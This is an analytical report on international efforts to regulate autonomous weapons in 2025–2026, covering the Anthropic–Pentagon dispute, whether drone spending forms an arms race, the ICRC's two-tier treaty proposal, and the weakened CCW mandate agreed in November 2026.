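The third column mixes a request, an estimate, a number of aircraft and an earmark. Prices also differ, and a million dollars buys far more drones in Kharkiv than in Ohio. For both reasons, the column is not a sound basis for ranking the countries.

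### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The sharpest US dispute over autonomous weapons has been between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the companies allow any lawful use of their models.

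Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence. But he argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run them, and that using the models this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He had offered to help the Pentagon with research on improving reliability, but said it had not accepted.

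Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, or for mass surveillance, which he said was illegal anyway. It would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" would include them if officials changed their minds, even though on Parnell's account the two sides barely disagreed about weapons. The Pentagon's objection was also fair, because voters cannot remove a software company's management the way they can remove a government that sets bad rules for its army.

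On 27 February Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. The next day the United States attacked Iran with Claude still built into Maven. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order and the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington let a parallel designation under another law stand while the case continued.

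The Pentagon continued to remove Anthropic's software. In mid-July, the air force told many of the largest military contractors to remove it from their weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper described the administration's approach to AI as driven more by whim and influence than by principles.

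OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said the terms kept its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction is limited because the department's directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal, saying that lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more thought than it had received.

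In 2017 the founders of more than 100 robotics and AI companies asked the UN to protect people from autonomous weapons. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

Guterres and Spoljaric relied on this kind of support when they wrote that "the architects of this technology are calling for limits". Many of them are, but they want different limits. Amodei's objection would disappear if the models became reliable enough, but the moral red line would still forbid a perfectly reliable machine from targeting people. JURIST reports that arms manufacturers have also sought more legal clarity, which a company might want in order to sell more weapons with less legal risk.

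### Whether it is an arms race

In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in armaments by two states or coalitions, resulting from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". By this definition, two countries that are both buying more drones are in an arms race only if each is buying them at least partly because the other is.

A simplified version of a model by the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson shows how much military spending can depend on how strongly rivals react to each other. In one example, two countries each want $10 billion of drones a year for their own reasons, and each adds 50 cents for every dollar the other spent the year before. Both budgets rise until they settle at $20 billion, half of which is due to the rivalry. If each adds 90 cents, the budgets settle at $100 billion. If each adds a dollar or more, they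 keep rising without limit. To tell which case applies to a real rivalry, a researcher would need both countries' spending figures over many years, and China does not publish its own.

The remaining evidence consists of officials' statements and the timing of their actions, some of which supports the idea of a race. US officials presented Replicator in 2023 as an answer to China's advantage in numbers. After the Beijing parade, Pentagon officials concluded that their programme for uncrewed combat aircraft lagged behind China's and pressed companies to speed up. Anduril then began making its Fury drone near Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

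But the air force had chosen Anduril to develop that aircraft in April 2024, well over a year before the parade. Alarm about China may have brought production forward by a few months without being the reason for the programme. US officials also justify their spending by pointing to Ukraine, which is not a rival. Marks compared a $100,000 drone with the $2 billion ship it might hit, and said the United States was "on the losing end" of that exchange. This would be a reason to buy cheap drones even if China had none. The timing also fits the theory poorly. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy moved China down to second priority, behind the defence of the homeland and the Western Hemisphere, yet the administration asked for the largest increase that year.

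Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military competition in AI should not be called an "arms race", because spending on it was too small a part of defence budgets and because AI is a general-purpose technology, which armies adopt for many tasks as they once adopted engines and computers. On this view, the buying is ordinary modernisation. The shares are still small. The $13.4 billion that the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in 2026 was a little over 1 percent of its budget, and even the full $54.6 billion would be less than 4 percent of the 2027 request. But autonomy is cheap, and a country can add it to thousands of drones by updating their software, so budget shares may understate the competition.

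Russia and Ukraine most clearly respond to each other's weapons. When one side jams drones, the other fits them with terminal guidance or fibre-optic cable, and both copy what works. Huntington's definition of an arms race excludes them because they are already at war. India and Pakistan fit it better. Pakistan raised its defence budget by about 20 percent in June 2025, a month after the two countries fought, and India announced a large increase in February 2026. However, these budgets cover all defence spending, not just AI, and India is also arming against China.

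The appeal's claim is easiest to defend if "race" means hurrying to adopt a technology before rivals do. That can be dangerous even when budgets grow slowly, because a government afraid of falling behind may test less to save time. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, studied six countries for UNIDIR. Its report, *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), describes military AI as another area in which great powers compete instead of cooperating. China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign the declaration in Spain, although it was not binding and would have required almost nothing of them. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* then warned of an "escalatory spiral" if armies use autonomous weapons without shared limits. What the Pentagon removes from its directive as an unnecessary barrier, and whether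 Beijing and Moscow then shorten their own testing, would be better early signs of a race than the size of the next budget request.

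## The proposed treaty and what states decided in November 2026

Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace* supports common rules on military AI, arguing that a government that tests its weapons slowly has less to fear if its rivals must do the same. The treaty that Guterres and Spoljaric want would set such rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the CCW's parties considered whether to start negotiating one, but settled for something weaker.

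### The proposal in two parts

The treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict all the others, an approach diplomats call two-tier. The ICRC (2026) asked states to negotiate the treaty as a new protocol, a separate agreement attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

The prohibitions would cover unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. According to JURIST, a weapon can be unpredictable by design or become so during use. It might be unpredictable from the start because it relies on a neural network that nobody can explain, or become so because its software keeps learning after deployment. Negotiators would need to set a threshold, because every autonomous weapon involves some uncertainty. A Harpy's crew, for example, can be fairly sure that it will hit a radar, but not which one. If they could not rule out an airport's radar or a television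 mast, the ICRC would have a case for banning it. Nobody has proposed a figure for how small the risk of hitting such a target must be.

The ban on targeting people would not need such a figure. The table shows how the two bans would apply to three kinds of weapon, along with the ICRC's limits on target, area, duration and force for all other autonomous weapons.

| | Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Drone that searches for tanks behind the front | Quadcopter that attacks anyone it detects |
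|---|---|---|---|
| Is it unpredictable? | Probably not, after decades of use | Depends on its testing and on whether its software changes | Possibly |
| Does it target people? | No | No, although the crews would die | Yes |
| What limits would apply? | Few new ones: it fires briefly, at military objects, and a sailor can switch it off | A small area, a short search, a cap on strikes, no civilians nearby | None that would make it legal |
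| Result | Allowed | Allowed within the limits | Banned |

Such a treaty would have little effect on navies and would matter most for drones that search for tanks. An army that wanted to search a whole district for six hours might have to limit the search to 20 minutes over a road that civilians had left. That would be a serious military disadvantage, because armies send these drones when they do not know where the tanks are.

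The proposal does not cover decision-support systems. States discussed them separately in Geneva in June 2026, at a meeting on military AI that the United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that Russia's representative there opposed any binding measures.

### The talks since 2014

The CCW's parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch. They then set up the GGE, which agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. In December 2021 a review conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to United Nations (2022). The ICRC called that decision one of several "missed opportunities". In 2023 the parties gave the GGE a narrower task, to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging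 its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group met formally on this for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 such states, including 66 parties to the CCW.

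### The September report

The report the GGE adopted on 4 September contains much of the second part of the proposal. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the GGE report's main measures. States should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human command, limit their targets, area and duration, and make it possible to deactivate them where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias and against bias in data and AI models.

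The report contains neither of the ICRC's two prohibitions. A few days later, the ICRC's delegate said that a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support throughout the talks but was not kept in the final text.

The Washington Post described on 26 September how the text became weaker, an account summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. They removed a requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Each country had brought around ten legal experts. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, adds that smaller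 delegations could not keep up with the changes.

According to IANS, Human Rights Watch found further cuts. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of autonomous weapons, so a treaty based on it might restrict their use while letting states build and stockpile them. The text also refers to IHL where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. That leaves out human rights law, which matters if police or border guards ever acquire these weapons.

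The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen, and neither government answered its questions. Statements at a preparatory meeting the following week support part of its account. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Brazil's delegate complains that reliability, predictability and traceability had appeared in every earlier version. Austria's delegate says that "a few delegations" had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Neither delegate names a country, so there is good public evidence of the deletions, but the evidence of who made them comes from the Post's sources and Human Rights Watch.

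The US delegate told the same meeting that the group had run out of time on some topics, such as when to review a weapon after someone modifies it. Lack of time may explain the omission of new proposals, but it does not explain the removal of words that had been in every draft. 谭 notes that several of the deleted provisions resemble the Pentagon's 2023 directive. US officials may have accepted such provisions as their own policy but not as an obligation to other countries, or they may have expected the revised directive to drop them.

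Supporters of a treaty decided that the weakened text was good enough. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls it "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". To rule out another round of discussions, the ICRC's delegate said in a dozen different ways that the GGE had completed its task, beginning with "finished, concluded, finalised and done".

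### The October vote

On 29 October the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, adopted a resolution urging the CCW's parties to move on to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The Assembly decides by majority, so the five opponents could not block the resolution, but the resolution does not oblige the CCW to do anything. The 163 votes also overstate support for binding rules, because the resolution, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, called for negotiations on an instrument, and a government that wanted only voluntary guidelines could vote for that. A closer measure is the count that Stop Killer Robots made midway through the November conference and published as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Even this total included states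 that were merely open to negotiating such an instrument, according to Jurist.

### The review conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Russia had done something similar in November 2024, when it refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the parties restricted the role of observers. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the parties held that whole meeting informally. In 2026 the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review how the convention was working, but they still negotiated over the GGE's next task.

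The main proposals differed on what the group should produce and how quickly.

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise put to the conference | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
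| Decision adopted | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which favours a treaty, and some of what he reports about Russia is hearsay from the corridors. According to Løvold, a clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

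On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. During the night the states that wanted a treaty gave way, accepting first a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without that presumption.

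At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer specified that the instrument would be a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

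### What the new mandate requires

The GGE has two years to write an instrument that explains which principles and requirements of IHL apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. It will also consider whether the law needs further development. In 2028 it is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The first session begins on 1 March 2027. According to 日本時事新聞, the parties endorsed the elements in the September report and agreed to add one full-time employee to the office that supports the convention.

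The new mandate could still lead to a treaty despite the loss of the word "negotiate". In 2019, the General Assembly used "elaborate" in a resolution that Russia itself sponsored, which set up a committee to write a convention on cybercrime. States adopted that convention in 2024. Unlike the 2019 resolution, however, the new mandate specifies only an instrument, not a convention. The GGE must also adopt its report by consensus, so any state can prevent it from recommending a protocol.

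The mandate still goes further than the previous one, which only required the group to list elements. The group must now produce the instrument itself, with a deadline a year earlier than the Americans had proposed for their first version. That may be difficult in 20 days of meetings, since the previous 30 days produced only a list.

### Why the United States and Russia objected

In a working paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, the United States argued that states can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can apply it without waiting for ratification. It also made its familiar arguments that autonomy can protect civilians and that the need for new legal restrictions is unproven.

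The point about revision is sound, since amending a treaty can take years. The point about speed is weaker, because under the timetable the United States proposed, the first version of its text would have been ready only at the end of 2029. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. The protocol on blinding lasers entered into force less than three years after it was adopted, so a protocol adopted in 2027 might bind its members by 2030. The United States had also refused to sign the non-binding declaration in Spain.

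Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons offered big advantages, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. If states did so, an agreement requiring human control would rule out almost nothing.

Other governments had reservations but did not join the two objectors. India's delegate wanted the GGE to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. China's delegate asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. Singapore's delegate said that binding rules would be ideal, but that a treaty without the states most capable of building these weapons would "hardly be considered effective".

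Austria's delegate had already argued that another round of deliberation would not settle what ten years of it had left open. The seven states that wanted a protocol within a year argued similarly in their working paper for the conference that governments should resolve the remaining disputes by negotiating. They were probably right about some of these disputes, because a government has little reason to reveal the limits it could accept until it is negotiating a text that might bind its rivals too. But negotiating does not help with a government that wants no limits at all.

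### How the Swiss, the ICRC and campaigners judged the result

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, and his foreign ministry defended the outcome. In a press release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the ministry calls the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Jurist reports that they said the consensus rule had put an immediate treaty mandate out of reach. Switzerland itself had wanted more. In September its delegate said that the aim remained a binding instrument and that merely extending the old mandate would not be enough. By that standard the result was disappointing but not a failure, because the parties did change the mandate.

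The ICRC said it regretted that states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. It was somewhat encouraged by the overwhelming number of states that had spoken in favour of negotiations.

Campaigners were harsher. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a US organisation that campaigns on AI risks, called the outcome "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk while armies were already deploying the technology. Tegmark's "empty" is too strong, because the mandate requires a finished text in two years, but the GGE could meet that deadline with a document that only restates existing law.

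### Could anyone check compliance?

Older arms-control agreements mostly covered things inspectors could see and count, such as tanks and missiles. Al Majalla points out that software is easy to copy, alter and pass on, and that a program that analyses pictures of crops can also analyse pictures of a battlefield. If inspectors found that all 1,000 drones in a warehouse waited for a pilot to confirm the target, an engineer could remove that step the next day with an update, and the drones would look the same. Armies would also refuse to show inspectors their code, because an enemy who learned how a drone recognises a tank could deceive it.

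Not every treaty needs inspections, though. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and the landmine treaty relies mainly on states to report on themselves. Such treaties work largely through governments that intend to comply. Their lawyers reject banned designs, their armies don't order them, and their companies have a smaller market for them.

Weapon logs and launch records would help investigators after an attack, provided they could tell which software the weapon had been running. To make this easier, an army could deposit a digital fingerprint of each software version with a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the software. It changes if anyone alters the software, but does not reveal how the software works. If the army later handed over a program for examination, investigators could check that it matched a registered version. They would still need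 wreckage with a readable copy, such as that of the drones in Zaporizhzhia, to prove that the weapon had been running this version.

### Treaties outside the CCW

States have twice gone outside the CCW to ban a weapon. After the CCW's parties stopped short of banning landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. In November 2006, a CCW review conference declined to start negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway began separate talks three months later, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008. The CCW's parties kept negotiating a weaker agreement until their talks collapsed in 2011.

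The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Members of the landmine treaty have nevertheless destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine, and the United States has sent Ukraine both cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. Since 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack. Their withdrawal supports Singapore's warning. 日本時事新聞 applies the same argument to Japan, which would be bound by a protocol that its neighbours could ignore.

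Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban this way than mines. By the 1990s many generals thought they could manage without anti-personnel mines, whereas armies today expect to depend more and more on autonomy. A mine is also an object that a government can collect and destroy. A partial ban is more likely to succeed, since no army admits to fielding autonomous weapons that hunt people, and it is easier to give up a weapon before soldiers rely on it.

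The protocol on blinding lasers is the best argument for staying in the CCW. States banned those weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in war, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026. But the ban covered a narrow class of weapon that few generals wanted, so states gave up little by accepting it.

States can also adopt a treaty by vote in the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

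The size of October's vote suggests that a majority in the Assembly might agree to start talks on autonomous weapons, but some of those governments would be reluctant. South Africa's delegate wanted a mandate to negotiate but cautioned against moving the subject out of the CCW, and South Korea's delegate warned against splitting the work between forums. The new mandate gives them a reason to wait until 2028. Løvold thinks states that are serious about protecting people will now have to go elsewhere. If they began early in 2027 and worked as fast as the states that banned cluster munitions, they would have a treaty text by the middle of 2028, before the parties received the GGE's report.
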